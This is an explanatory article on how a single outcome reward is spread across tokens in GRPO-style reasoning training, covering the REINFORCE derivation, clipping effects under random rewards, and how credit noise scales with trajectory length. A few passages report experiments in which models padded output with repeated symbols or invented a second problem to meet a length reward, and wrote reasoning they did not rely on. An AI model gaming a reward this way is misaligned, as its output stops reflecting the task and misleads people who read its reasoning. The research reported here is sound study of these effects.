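# How trajectory length affects the noise in per-token credit when reasoning is trained on outcome rewards

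## How does one final reward reach every token?

Outcome-based reinforcement learning is a common way to train language models to reason. The model attempts a problem, and an automatic checker compares its final answer with the known one or runs its code against tests. Training then adjusts the model to make successful attempts more likely. The checker returns one number for the whole attempt, usually 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and does not score the reasoning separately.

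A language model generates text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each step, it uses the prefix (the prompt and all tokens generated so far) to compute a probability for each token in its vocabulary, then samples the next token from those probabilities. The rule that maps prefixes to probabilities is the policy $\pi_\theta$, where $\theta$ denotes the model's parameters. Sampling continues until the model generates an end marker. The resulting sequence, including both reasoning and answer, is a trajectory. Its length $T$ is the number of tokens in it, and the single number the checker assigns to it is the outcome reward $R$.

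Trajectories have become long. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of methods for working out which actions caused an outcome, gives lengths of about 500 tokens for grade-school problems, 10,000 to 30,000 or more for hard competition mathematics, and 100,000 to 500,000 for agents that work through a task over many turns with tools. A reward of 0 or 1 carries at most one bit of information about all the tokens in a trajectory combined.

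A long trajectory contains many choices that probably made no difference to the answer, such as a connective, an aside, or a remark about how the problem looks. Training still makes those choices more likely when the answer was right and less likely when it was wrong. These chance changes may cancel out and only slow learning. But if they accumulate, and do so faster in longer trajectories, long outcome-based training could shape thoughts that nobody meant to reward. This matters because people read the reasoning text to find out how a model reached its answer.

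### From the reward to the gradient

Training tries to raise the expected reward, which is the average of $R$ over all the trajectories the model might write for a prompt, with likelier trajectories counting for more. Write $p_\theta(y)$ for the probability of trajectory $y$. The gradient of the expected reward, the direction in parameter space in which it rises fastest, is

$$\nabla_\theta \sum_y p_\theta(y)\,R(y) \;=\; \sum_y R(y)\,\nabla_\theta p_\theta(y) \;=\; \sum_y p_\theta(y)\,R(y)\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y).$$

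The last step uses only the rule that the gradient of $\log p$ is $\nabla p / p$. It makes the method practical because the right-hand side is now an average over the model's own trajectories, which a training program can estimate from a sample instead of summing over every possible text. Williams introduced this estimate in 1992 under the name REINFORCE.

Now the tokens come in. The probability of a trajectory is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given its prefix, and the logarithm of a product is a sum. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes this, for a prompt $x$, as

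$$\log p_\theta(y) \;=\; \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

The gradient of each token's log-probability is its score, the direction in parameter space that makes the token more likely after its prefix. The final reward multiplies the sum of these scores, so it multiplies the score of every token in the trajectory.

Suppose the model has only two tokens to choose from, and a single adjustable number (a logit) sets the probability $p$ of the first. The score with respect to that logit is $1-p$ if the model draws the first token and $-p$ if it draws the second. So a token that the model was 99% sure to write has a score of only 0.01, and its probability hardly changes whatever the reward, while a surprising token has a score that is large in magnitude.

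With rewards of 0 and 1, wrong trajectories contribute nothing to the plain estimate, while correct ones raise the probability of every token they contain. The usual remedy is to subtract a baseline, an estimate of the typical reward for the prompt, from the reward. The difference is the advantage $A$, which is positive for a trajectory that did better than expected and negative for one that did worse. Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026) point out in *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization* that a baseline that depends only on the prompt doesn't change the estimate's average, because scores average to zero, and that a well-chosen baseline makes the estimate less noisy.

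The advantage times a token's score is the token credit, the push that this one token contributes. Sum the credits over the tokens of a trajectory, average over the $N$ trajectories in the batch, and the estimate is complete:

$$\hat g \;=\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} A_i \sum_{t=1}^{T_i} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_{i,t}\mid x_i, y_{i,<t}).$$

The training program moves the parameters a small step along $\hat g$, samples fresh trajectories from the slightly changed model, and repeats.

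### GRPO on a group of four

Methods differ mostly in where the baseline comes from. One option is a critic, a second learned model that predicts the final reward from a prefix. Critics take a lot of memory and compute because they are typically about as large as the model being trained. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which doesn't need a critic. In GRPO, the model generates a group of $G$ trajectories for the same prompt, and the group's average reward is the baseline.

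If a group of four trajectories earns rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 1, the mean is 0.5, and subtracting it gives advantages of +0.5, −0.5, −0.5 and +0.5. The original GRPO then divides these by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, also 0.5, to get +1, −1, −1 and +1. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) introduces a variant, Dr. GRPO (for "done right"), that skips this division, leaving the advantages at ±0.5.

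Dividing by the standard deviation doubles every advantage in an evenly split group and increases them slightly more in an uneven one. With rewards 1, 0, 0, 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so the success goes from +0.75 to about +1.73 and each failure from −0.25 to about −0.58. When all four rewards are the same, every advantage is zero and the group contributes nothing.

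A careful reader may object that the group mean contains the trajectory's own reward, so that it isn't really a baseline that depends on the prompt alone. The objection is right, and harmless in this case. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, show that subtracting the full group mean gives $(G-1)/G$ times what one would get from the mean of the *other* trajectories. In the group above, the first trajectory's three companions average 1/3, which leaves an advantage of 2/3, and three quarters of that is the 0.5 already found. The step size absorbs the constant. (GRPO also limits how far a single update can shift a token's probability and penalises drift away from a reference model. Neither affects how rewards turn into advantages.)

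Every token gets the trajectory's whole advantage rather than a share of it. Bay and Yearick describe the advantage as "broadcast" to the tokens. A ten-token trajectory with an advantage of +0.5 produces ten gradient terms, each multiplied by 0.5, and a 10,000-token trajectory with the same advantage produces ten thousand terms with the same multiplier. GRPO therefore assigns no credit *within* a trajectory, as Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026) put it in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*.

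The misreading is understandable, because the loss in *DeepSeekMath* contains a factor of one over the trajectory's length. That factor scales down each token's contribution to the gradient after the advantage has been copied to every token. Dr. GRPO removes both this factor and the division by the standard deviation. Whether to keep the length factor is a separate decision that also affects noise.

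### One action or T actions

A model's answer can be treated as a trajectory of $T$ actions, one per token, or as a single action consisting of the entire text. In *AlphaGo Podcast Errata*, a note dated 19 May, the researcher Eric Jang (2026) withdrew a comparison of the two that he had made in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He had suggested that the single-action description makes the gradient less noisy, reasoning that variance grows quadratically with length in the many-step version.

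The correction takes little algebra. Write $s_t$ for the score of token $t$. With the text as one action, the estimate is the reward times the score of the whole text:

$$\hat g_{\text{single}} = R\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y) = R\sum_{t=1}^{T} s_t .$$

With each token as an action, the standard estimate multiplies each score by the rewards that arrive from that point on, since a token cannot have influenced anything earlier. Call this amount $G_t$:

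$$\hat g_{\text{multi}} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} G_t\, s_t .$$

If the only reward comes at the end, the rewards still to come add up to $R$ at every position. Then $G_t = R$ for all $t$, and the two lines are equal on every sample, not just on average, so neither is noisier than the other. Any effect of length has to come from the sum of scores, which is present in both.

With a single final reward, the single-action and token-by-token descriptions are equivalent as long as both use the same baseline. A critic that predicts success from each prefix breaks the equivalence, because it gives each token its own advantage, which only the token-by-token description allows. Rewards for intermediate steps also break it. In that case the token-by-token version has lower variance, because it leaves out of each token's credit the rewards that came before it, while the single-action version keeps them. Ahmadian,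 Cremer and colleagues (2024) argued for the single-action view in *Back to Basics* because no true reward attaches to a partial text. However, the methods they compared differed in their baselines and in their reliance on a critic, so their results are evidence about those choices.

### Incidental and decisive tokens

Suppose the prompt is 47 + 38 and the model writes, "So 7 + 8 = 15, write 5 and carry 1. Then 4 + 3 + 1 = 8, and the answer is 85." If opening with "Thus" instead of "So" would have left the chance of a correct answer the same, the opening word is an incidental token, meaning that its choice, given the prefix, doesn't change the distribution of the final reward. The carried digit is a decisive token, meaning that its choice, given the prefix, changes the chance of success. If the model had written "carry 0", it would most likely have answered 75. The appendix to *What Can You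 Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) gives a similar example from theorem proving, contrasting the choice of a lemma with tokens that are there only for grammar, and GRPO multiplies both by the same advantage.

The definitions are relative to a model and a prefix. For example, "Thus" could be decisive for a model that tends to write more tersely and make more errors after it. A decisive token need not be a mistake. The *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024), which calls such tokens pivotal, describes an equation that can be solved by cross-multiplying or by multiplying both sides by each denominator in turn. Both methods are valid, but the model was more reliable when it cross-multiplied.

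Researchers find decisive tokens by stopping the model before and after a token, letting it finish the solution many times from each point, and comparing the success rates. Ko, Lee and colleagues did this in *Cliff Tokens* (2026), with 64 continuations per position for seven models on mathematics problems. In one solution, a Llama model had to factorise 1,092, which is 2 · 2 · 3 · 7 · 13, and wrote a 7 where the 3 belonged. The solution was still recoverable before that digit, but most continuations after it ended on a wrong answer. Of 1,610 solutions, 358 contained at least one such sharp drop in the success rate.

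That count misses tokens with small effects. When the chance of success is near one half, the difference between two success rates, each estimated from 64 continuations, has a standard error of about 0.09, so the method cannot detect a token that shifts the chance of success by two percentage points. "Incidental" in the strict sense is therefore an idealisation, since a measurement can show only that a token had no effect large enough to detect.

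An ideal credit scheme would give each token the change it caused in the chance of success. *OPPO* (2026), a proposal for token-level credit, uses this change as its reference quantity. The changes over a trajectory add up to the final reward minus the chance of success at the start. Under the ideal scheme, the tokens would therefore split a fixed sum, and incidental tokens would get none of it.

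### The average push and its scatter

Token credit is random because the trajectory is random. Its expectation is the average credit over all the trajectories the model might have written, and describes where training tends to move a token's probability in the long run. Its variance is the average squared distance from that expectation, and describes how far the credit from a single sample can differ from it.

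A toy version of the sum above shows the difference. The model opens with "So" or "Thus" with equal probability, carries 1 or 0 with equal probability, and gets the answer right whenever it carries 1. Each choice has its own logit, so every score is +0.5 or −0.5. Here is a possible group of four, with Dr. GRPO's advantages.

| Attempt | Opening word | Carried digit | Reward | Advantage | Push towards "So" | Push towards carrying 1 |
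|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | So | 1 | 1 | +0.5 | +0.25 | +0.25 |
| 2 | So | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.25 | +0.25 |
| 3 | Thus | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | +0.25 | +0.25 |
| 4 | So | 1 | 1 | +0.5 | +0.25 | +0.25 |
| Average | | | | | +0.125 | +0.25 |

In the third row the model wrote "Thus" and failed, so the update pushes "Thus" down and "So" up. Over the whole group, "So" gains half as much as the correct digit, purely because it appeared in both successes and only one of the failures. In general, by Bay and Yearick's identity, a group's update is the average score of its correct trajectories minus the average score of its wrong ones, times a factor that depends on how evenly the group split. The update therefore pushes up whatever happens to be more common among the successes.

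With the baseline fixed at 0.5, the model's true success rate, the push towards carrying 1 is +0.25 in every attempt, so its expectation is 0.25 and its variance is zero. The push towards "So" is +0.25 half the time and −0.25 the other half, so its expectation is zero and its variance is 0.0625. The pushes towards the decisive digit and the incidental word are equally large in any single attempt, and differ only in that the push towards the incidental word changes sign between attempts.

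## Is the average credit of an irrelevant token really zero?

In the toy sum, the push towards "So" averaged to zero. That didn't depend on the model choosing its opening word with even odds, or on the baseline equalling its true success rate. An incidental token's average credit is zero whatever the probabilities, and this can be proved in two steps.

Start with the score alone. Fix a prefix $h$ and average the score over every token $a$ that the model might write next, weighting each by its probability:

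$$\mathbb{E}[s_t \mid h] \;=\; \sum_a \pi_\theta(a\mid h)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a\mid h) \;=\; \sum_a \nabla_\theta\, \pi_\theta(a\mid h) \;=\; \nabla_\theta\, 1 \;=\; 0.$$

Token probabilities always sum to one, so changing the parameters cannot change their total. Suppose a model opens with "So" 90% of the time and "Thus" the other 10%. If a single logit controls this choice, the score is +0.1 for "So" and −0.9 for "Thus", so the average score is 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.

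Now bring in the reward. By definition, the choice of an incidental token doesn't change the distribution of $R$ given the prefix. The reward and the score are therefore independent given $h$, and the average of their product is the product of their averages:

$$\mathbb{E}[R\, s_t \mid h] \;=\; \mathbb{E}[R\mid h]\;\mathbb{E}[s_t\mid h] \;=\; 0.$$

This holds at every prefix, so it holds on average over prefixes. It also holds for every parameter, because the score is a vector with one entry per parameter.

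GRPO multiplies the score by an advantage instead of the raw reward, but the advantage depends only on the group's rewards. The token cannot influence the other trajectories' rewards, which come from separate samples, and its own trajectory's reward is independent of it by assumption. Any function of these rewards is therefore independent of the score, so its product with the score averages to zero. This remains true when GRPO subtracts the group mean, divides by the group's standard deviation, or discards groups in which all rewards agree.

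Including a trajectory's own reward in the group mean multiplies the average credit by $(G-1)/G$, which leaves it at zero for an incidental token. The standard deviation matters for decisive tokens. Zhou and colleagues cite a proof by Davis and Recht that GRPO maximises an arcsine transformation of the expected reward instead of the expected reward itself.

The proof doesn't cover a multiplier that includes the trajectory's length, because an otherwise irrelevant token can change that length. Training in practice also differs from the proof's setup in other ways.

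### Words that only look idle

A reader cannot tell from a token's content whether it is irrelevant, because every token is part of the prefix for all later tokens. Even a phrase with no mathematics in it can determine what kind of solution follows.

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, forced several models to begin every answer with the sentence "Let's solve this using Python", although none of the models could run code. The sentence gives no information about any problem, yet on MATH-500, a benchmark of 500 mathematics problems, it raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 49.4% to 64.4% and lowered that of Llama3.2-3B-Instruct from 36.8% to 8.2%.

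For a choice between two words, the average credit is easy to work out. Suppose the model writes the first word with probability $p$, and its success rate is $q_1$ after the first word and $q_2$ after the second. The average push towards the first word is

$$p(1-p)\,(q_1-q_2).$$

With even odds and a difference of two percentage points, the average credit is 0.005. A single push in the same setting is about 0.25, fifty times as large. Over many batches the small average outweighs the noise, though in any one batch the credit of such a word looks like pure noise. If a connective or a "Wait" becomes more common during training, a small real benefit is one possible reason.

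### A reward that makes every token incidental

Shao and colleagues also, in effect, tested the proof directly. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO, using 16 trajectories per prompt, but instead of using a checker, they gave each trajectory a reward of 1 with probability one half. Because this reward is independent of the text, every token is incidental and its average credit should be zero.

After 300 steps of training on random rewards, the model's accuracy on MATH-500 had risen by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points when correct answers were rewarded. Giving the random reward with probability 0.7, 0.3 or even 0.001 also produced large gains. A probability of zero changed nothing, because there is no training signal when all rewards in a group are equal. The effect depended heavily on the model. Rewards unrelated to correctness almost never helped Llama and OLMo models,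 and sometimes made them worse.

The most visible change in the Qwen model's text was that it wrote more Python. Before training, 65% of its solutions contained code, with outputs the model made up. Those solutions were right 60.9% of the time, and solutions without code were right 28.0% of the time. Training on coin-flip rewards raised the share with code to as much as 95.6%. If the two accuracies had stayed fixed, this shift alone would have added about ten percentage points to overall accuracy, roughly half of the gain.

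Training had therefore pushed the model in a consistent direction even though the reward carried no information. Shao and colleagues proposed that the cause was clipping, GRPO's limit on how far a single round of updates can move a token's probability.

Clipping matters because training programs reuse their samples. In this experiment each round of sampling produced 64 × 16 = 1,024 trajectories, and the program updated the model on 128 of them at a time. From the second update on, the samples were stale: an older version of the model, $\pi_{\text{old}}$, had written them. GRPO corrects for this by multiplying the advantage by the ratio $r = \pi_\theta / \pi_{\text{old}}$ of the token's current probability to its old one. The ratio by itself keeps the average at zero, as long as the program has not already trained on the same sample:

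$$\sum_a \pi_{\text{old}}(a\mid h)\,\frac{\pi_\theta(a\mid h)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a\mid h)}\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid h) \;=\; \sum_a\nabla_\theta\,\pi_\theta(a\mid h) \;=\; 0.$$

Clipping breaks the balance between pushes up and pushes down. With the usual limit of 0.2, a token whose probability has risen above 1.2 times its old value gets no further push up, and one whose probability has fallen below 0.8 times its old value gets no further push down. Pushes back towards the old probability still go through. Under a coin-flip reward, positive and negative advantages balance on average, so the average push on a token outside these limits is back towards its old probability.

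| Current ratio $r$ | Effect of a positive advantage | Effect of a negative advantage | Average push on the token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.8 | Raises the probability | None | Up |
| 0.8 to 1.2 | Raises the probability | Lowers the probability | Zero |
| Above 1.2 | None | Lowers the probability | Down |

This clipping rule affects likely and unlikely tokens differently. Shao and colleagues compare a token with an old probability of 0.85 with one at 0.02. The first would have to reach 1.02 to hit the upper limit, which is impossible, so only the lower limit can apply and clipping can only push the token's probability up. The second hits the upper limit at 0.024, so both limits can apply. Over many rounds, the model should therefore concentrate on what it already tends to write, which for Qwen2.5-Math-7B was Python.

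To check this, they removed clipping in three ways. They switched it off in the code in one, and in the other two they changed the batch sizes so that the program made only one update per round of sampling, which keeps the ratio at exactly 1. Code became more frequent only in the run with clipping. Without clipping, accuracy did not improve robustly, rising with some random seeds and falling with others.

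### The dispute over clipping

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, repeated the experiment with the same model and main settings and got nearly the opposite result. Over several independent runs, accuracy often improved without clipping and could decline with it. Clipping affected about 0.1% of tokens on average and never more than 0.2%.

They support this with a bound showing that, for their settings, the average size of the unclipped term in a trajectory's objective is at least 17 times the average size of the correction from clipping. They conclude that clipping provides no meaningful learning signal. This argument is weaker than their runs, because it compares the sizes of the terms when the question is about their averages. Under a coin-flip reward, the large term changes sign from one trajectory to the next and averages to zero. If a correction 17 times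 smaller always had the same sign, its sum would match the typical size of the large term's sum after about 17², or roughly 290, independent trajectories, and each training round uses 1,024. Whether the correction is that consistent is an open question, but its small size doesn't rule out a meaningful signal.

Their own explanation starts from how a coin mislabels correct and incorrect trajectories. If $n_c$ of the $G$ trajectories in a group are correct, accurate rewards would give the correct ones a total advantage of $n_c(G-n_c)/G$, before any division by the standard deviation. Chen and colleagues show that random rewards remove all of this advantage on average, and that the loss has a variance of $n_c(G-n_c)/4G$. For a group of 16 with 8 correct, the ideal total and the expected loss are both 4, and the variance is 1. With 14 correct, both are 1.75, and the variance is about 0.44.

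The smaller variance would explain why stronger models train more smoothly on random rewards. But the expected loss equals the ideal total in every case, so correct trajectories gain nothing on average. The theoretical model therefore repeats the zero-average result and cannot explain a systematic improvement.

Another explanation is contamination, meaning that the Qwen models had seen the benchmark's problems before this training. According to Chen and colleagues, *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes the gains to reinforcement of memorised solutions, and *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) describes a switch inside the network from reasoning to recall. Chen and colleagues answer that a Llama model distilled from a stronger reasoning model also improved, from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps of training without clipping, before its gradients exploded. But they also report that the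 model's base and its teacher both show contamination on the same benchmark, so this is not a clean counterexample. Contamination would explain why a shift towards old habits raises the score, but not what causes the shift.

The groups disagree less about how clipping changes the model's output. Shao and colleagues saw the average probability of the sampled tokens rise with clipping and stay roughly level without it. Chen and colleagues saw entropy, a measure of how varied the model's output is, fall with clipping and rise without it. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports the same fall under random rewards for models from three families, and for rewards drawn from several distributions. So clipping does seem to give incidental tokens a small average push towards what the model already tends to write. The groups dispute whether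 this push raised accuracy. Shao and colleagues originally left the exact mechanism to future work, but the abstract of their February 2026 revision presents clipping bias as the explanation.

The rise in entropy without clipping shows that updates can change entropy even when the average push is exactly zero. Probabilities respond nonlinearly to pushes, so equal pushes up and down need not cancel. Chen and colleagues analyse an idealised update with random rewards and find that, for a choice between two options, entropy falls on average when the likelier option has a probability below about 0.82 and rises when that probability is higher. The effect is proportional to the square of the step size.

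### When the optimizer ignores size

So far, we have assumed that each push moves the parameters in proportion to its size. But most language models are trained with Adam or a similar optimizer, which divides a running average of each parameter's gradient by a running measure of that gradient's typical size. As a result, a parameter with small gradients moves about as far as one with large gradients. However, an irrelevant token's credit often averages to zero only because a few large pushes in one direction balance many small ones in the other.

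Suppose, as an extreme case, that only one trajectory in a group of 16 succeeds. With division by the standard deviation, its advantage is +3.87 and each failure's is −0.26. The model again opens with "So" nine times in ten, and the opening has no effect on success. The ordinary average push is zero.

Now replace the optimizer with one that takes the same step whatever the size of the gradient and uses only its sign, updating after every trajectory. The advantage is positive with probability 1/16, and the score is positive with probability 0.9. The average step towards "So" becomes

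$$\left(\tfrac{1}{16}-\tfrac{15}{16}\right)(0.9-0.1) \;=\; -0.7.$$

A word with no effect on the reward now becomes steadily less likely. The direction of this change depends on the difficulty of the prompt. With one failure in 16 instead of one success, the average step would be +0.7.

Real training sums many gradients before each step, and in this example summing over even a single group reverses the bias. Suppose we add the group's 16 gradients and then take the sign of the total. Nine times in ten, the one success opened with "So", and the total is usually slightly positive. Otherwise it opened with "Thus", and the total is strongly negative. The totals still average to zero, but the sign is positive about 71% of the time and negative about 10% (the rest are ties), so the average step is now about +0.61.

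Summing over many groups weakens the bias. As more independent terms are added, the distribution of the total becomes more symmetric, and the average of its sign shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of groups. For 64 groups with one success each, that average is about +0.04. Groups with one failure push the other way and cancel part of the remaining bias. Adam also produces less bias than a pure sign rule, because its estimate of typical gradient size changes slowly and barely reacts to the current gradient. The example is arithmetic and doesn't measure any real training run, but it shows that unbiased gradients can produce biased steps, and that the direction of the bias can depend on the batch size and the difficulty of the prompts.

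### Telling noise from bias

If an apparently useless phrase becomes more common during training, the cause may be chance or one of these systematic effects, and a single run cannot distinguish them. Repeating the training from the same starting model with different random seeds, which change the sampled trajectories and the order of the prompts, can. The phrase will become more common in some runs and less common in others if the cause is chance, but will consistently become more common if the cause is systematic.

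More training makes it easier to distinguish a constant average push from chance. Independent chance pushes add up to a displacement that grows with the square root of the number of updates, whereas a constant average push adds up in proportion to that number. A phrase's slight rise in one short run is weak evidence of a constant push, but a rise in all eight of eight long runs is hard to explain by chance.

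Even when a phrase repeatedly becomes more common, the cause is unclear. The phrase may help, or clipping or the optimizer may favour it. Coin-flip rewards can serve as a control. If the phrase also becomes more common with random rewards, the training procedure is responsible. If it does so only with real rewards, the reward is responsible, either directly or through other tokens. Token probabilities depend on shared parameters, so training that makes a decisive token more likely can also make an incidental one more likely, even though the incidental token's own credit averages to zero.

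The coin-flip experiments fit this scheme only in part. The unclipped runs of Shao and colleagues look like chance, since accuracy rose for some seeds and fell for others. The unclipped runs of Chen and colleagues improved too often for chance to be a convincing explanation. One conjecture is that the starting model was in a poor state that almost any disturbance would improve. Shao and colleagues found that meaningless placeholder text in the prompt could raise the model's initial score considerably. If the conjecture is right, accuracy could rise on average while the average push on every token stayed at zero, because accuracy is not a linear function of the parameters.

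### Does outcome training reinforce useless text?

In a single trajectory, training reinforces whatever accompanied success, whether or not it contributed, as the toy group showed. This is a common explanation for why reasoning models often write text that doesn't help them reach the answer, but it conflicts with the proof when applied to the average push.

The prefix fixes everything the network has computed before it selects a token, so the only new thing about the token is the random draw that selected it. That draw works like a randomised experiment. If the choice of token is correlated with success on average, the choice must have changed the chance of success. Text that accompanies success only because both follow from something earlier gets an average credit of zero.

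Text that is useless now may have been useful earlier in training. Suppose that early on, a model adds 47 and 38 correctly more often when it writes down the carried digit. The credit for writing the digit is positive, so the model does it more often. Later the network learns to do the sum in one step. The carried digit no longer affects the answer, so its average credit falls to zero, and the outcome reward neither strengthens the habit nor removes it. Useless text is therefore evidence against zero average credit only if it kept becoming more common after it stopped affecting the answer.

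Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, measured how much the reasoning mattered on 40 tasks, mostly with Qwen2.5-3B. For their first measure, causal importance, they cut the reasoning off after each token in turn and made the model answer at once. They then compared the probability of the model's eventual answer at that point with its probability after the full reasoning. The measure is near zero if the answer was as likely at the start as at the end. Their second measure, sufficiency, is whether another model draws the same answer from the reasoning with and without seeing the question.

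During training, causal importance fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and sufficiency fell on 17. Causal importance ended below 0.1 on 18 tasks. Yu and colleagues then trained models to answer without reasoning. On average, these models scored about five points higher than the reasoning models on tasks where both measures had ended low, and 18 points lower on the other tasks.

This is good evidence that outcome training can leave a model writing text it doesn't use. It is not evidence that training reinforces such text. Reasoning grew longer mainly on the tasks where the two measures were high, and on some of the others, such as a matrix-manipulation task, it shrank to a vague plan. When Yu and colleagues added causal importance to the reward, the model began to rely on its reasoning more, and its accuracy stayed about the same. That is what one would expect if the outcome reward had been indifferent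 between used and unused reasoning. (Cutting text off is also a different test from replacing a token. A passage the model could do without might still mislead it if one of its digits were wrong.)

The seed test applies more directly to *Exploring Reinforcement Learning Effects on Chain-of-Thought Legibility*, a project from the autumn 2025 cohort of the SPAR research programme. Its researchers trained small reasoning models with GRPO on grade-school mathematics problems. They raised the sampling temperature to 1.5, which gives unlikely tokens a better chance of being chosen, and added a small bonus for varied output. During training the models wrote more and more nonsense, including stray words, fragments of code and characters from other scripts, while accuracy held steady or improved. The reasoning that led to the answer stayed legible between the fragments, and the models seemed to have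 learned to ignore the nonsense.

Many of the same odd tokens, among them "Schedulers" and "Illuminate", appeared in independent runs with different seeds. That looks like a systematic push, but there are two reasons for caution. First, all the runs started from the same model, and at a high temperature the same unlikely tokens will tend to appear in every run, with or without reinforcement. Evidence of a push would therefore be an increase in these tokens that repeats across runs, and several runs did show an increase. Second, the bonus directly rewards unlikely text, so these tokens were relevant to the reward the models received. Without the bonus, or at a temperature of 1.3, the researchers saw little or no nonsense on these problems.

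Two of their other set-ups have the same difficulty. When they rewarded the model for moving away from its original behaviour, it solved the problem and then filled the end of its output with hundreds of repeated symbols. When they rewarded answers close to 500 tokens long, it sometimes invented a second problem to fill the space. In both cases, a reward term other than the outcome led training to reinforce useless text.

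In one run that comes closer to this case, the model trained on a larger set of about 64,000 problems, at a temperature of 1.5 and with no bonus for variety. It still learned to write occasional nonsense, and kept doing so when sampled at the normal temperature of 1. The researchers suggest that it first sharpened its probabilities to offset the high temperature, then slowly learned to tolerate the noise. Tolerance would fit the proof well, because a stray token that the model can ignore no longer lowers the chance of success, so the pressure to remove it disappears.

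But tolerance alone doesn't explain why nonsense should become more common at the normal temperature. Chance or a software mismatch could explain it. If the program samples tokens at a temperature of 1.5 but computes their scores at a temperature of 1, the scores no longer average to zero. At prefixes that usually lead to success, the average update then moves the model towards the flatter distribution, which gives odd tokens more probability. Repeating this run with several seeds, and then with coin-flip rewards, would help to separate these possibilities.

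## Does a longer trajectory make the credit noisier?

If an incidental token's average credit is zero, the credit it receives is only noise, and the size of that noise doesn't depend on the trajectory's length. But the update sums the credit of every token, and the variance of that sum grows roughly in proportion to the number of uncertain choices the model made. If the useful part of the gradient stays the same size, a trajectory with 16 times as many uncertain choices has about a quarter of the signal-to-noise ratio.

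### The credit of one token

Suppose the baseline is fixed at the model's true success rate $p$ on the prompt. The advantage is then $1-p$ with probability $p$ and $-p$ otherwise, so its mean square is $p(1-p)$. Since an incidental token's score is independent of the reward, the variance of its credit is

$$\mathrm{Var}(A\,s_t) \;=\; p(1-p)\;\mathbb{E}\|s_t\|^2 .$$

The second factor is the token's mean squared score. The length $T$ does not appear in the formula. The opening word in the toy example has a variance of 0.0625 whether the trajectory has 50 tokens or 16,000. If longer problems are also harder, $p$ changes and so does the variance, but for the same word it cannot exceed 0.0625. If GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, the factor $p(1-p)$ becomes about 1.

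The formula assumes that the mean squared score doesn't depend on the attempt's chance of success. If the model's next-token distribution is more spread out on attempts that are likely to fail, the squared score and the squared advantage are correlated and can't be averaged separately. At $p = 1/2$ they still can be, because the squared advantage is 1/4 for both successes and failures.

### Adding up the tokens

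The update uses the sum of the scores, $s_1 + \dots + s_T$. The squared length of this sum contains the squared length of each of the $T$ scores and a cross term for each of the $T(T-1)/2$ pairs of tokens. A trajectory of 1,000 tokens has 499,500 pairs, so how fast the squared length of the sum grows with $T$ depends on whether the cross terms cancel.

They do, on average. Take two positions $i < j$. By the time the model chooses token $j$, token $i$ is part of the prefix $h_j$, so its score is already fixed. The score of token $j$ averages to zero given that prefix, and so

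$$\mathbb{E}[\,s_i\cdot s_j \mid h_j\,] \;=\; s_i\cdot \mathbb{E}[\,s_j\mid h_j\,] \;=\; 0 .$$

Only the squared scores remain:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big\|\sum_{t=1}^{T}s_t\Big\|^2 \;=\; \sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}\|s_t\|^2 \;\le\; C\,T,$$

where $C$ is an upper limit on the mean squared score of any token. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Optimal Token Baseline*, compare the sum to a random walk, which after 10,000 steps of equal size is typically about 100 steps from its starting point.

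The argument holds even when the words depend on each other. Suppose a model opens each of ten sentences with "So" or "Thus", choosing the first at even odds and then repeating its previous choice 90% of the time. The scores are uncorrelated even though the words are strongly correlated, because each score averages to zero given the words before it. If one logit shifts all ten choices, the mean squared scores add up to 0.25 + 9 × 0.09 = 1.06, compared with 2.5 for ten independent choices at even odds. A consistent habit is therefore less noisy than an inconsistent one, because the model's later choices are more predictable.

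A final reward between 0 and 1 cannot lengthen the vector it multiplies, so the expected squared gradient is also at most $CT$. If the reward is either 0 or 1, a fixed baseline $b$ strictly between 0 and 1 also gives a lower limit, because the squared advantage is either $b^2$ or $(1-b)^2$. For $b = 0.3$, the expected squared gradient lies between 0.09 and 0.49 times the sum of the mean squared scores. If the average squared score per token stays the same as trajectories get longer, both limits grow linearly with length.

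Real trajectories vary in length. *COPC* (2026), a proposal for training on trajectories from older versions of a model, handles this by having every position after the end marker contribute zero. Doing the same in this derivation replaces $T$ with the average length, as long as $C$ bounds the mean squared score after every prefix.

### What is left of the quadratic claim

In his interview with Patel, Jang wrote the gradient as a sum of rewards times a sum of scores, squared the product and concluded that its variance contains a term that "grows quadratically with T". His erratum calls this "not quite correct" but keeps a quadratic worst case, based on the identity

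$$\mathrm{Var}\Big(R\sum_t s_t\Big) \;=\; \sum_t \mathrm{Var}(R\,s_t)\;+\;2\sum_{i<j}\mathrm{Cov}(R\,s_i,\,R\,s_j).$$

The identity is right, and *COPC* derives the same decomposition without assuming that token contributions are independent. Jang points out that there are $T(T-1)/2$ covariances, so the variance would grow as $T^2$ if every pair of tokens had a positive covariance. That growth would also require the covariances to stay the same size as the trajectory got longer, which a bounded outcome reward rules out.

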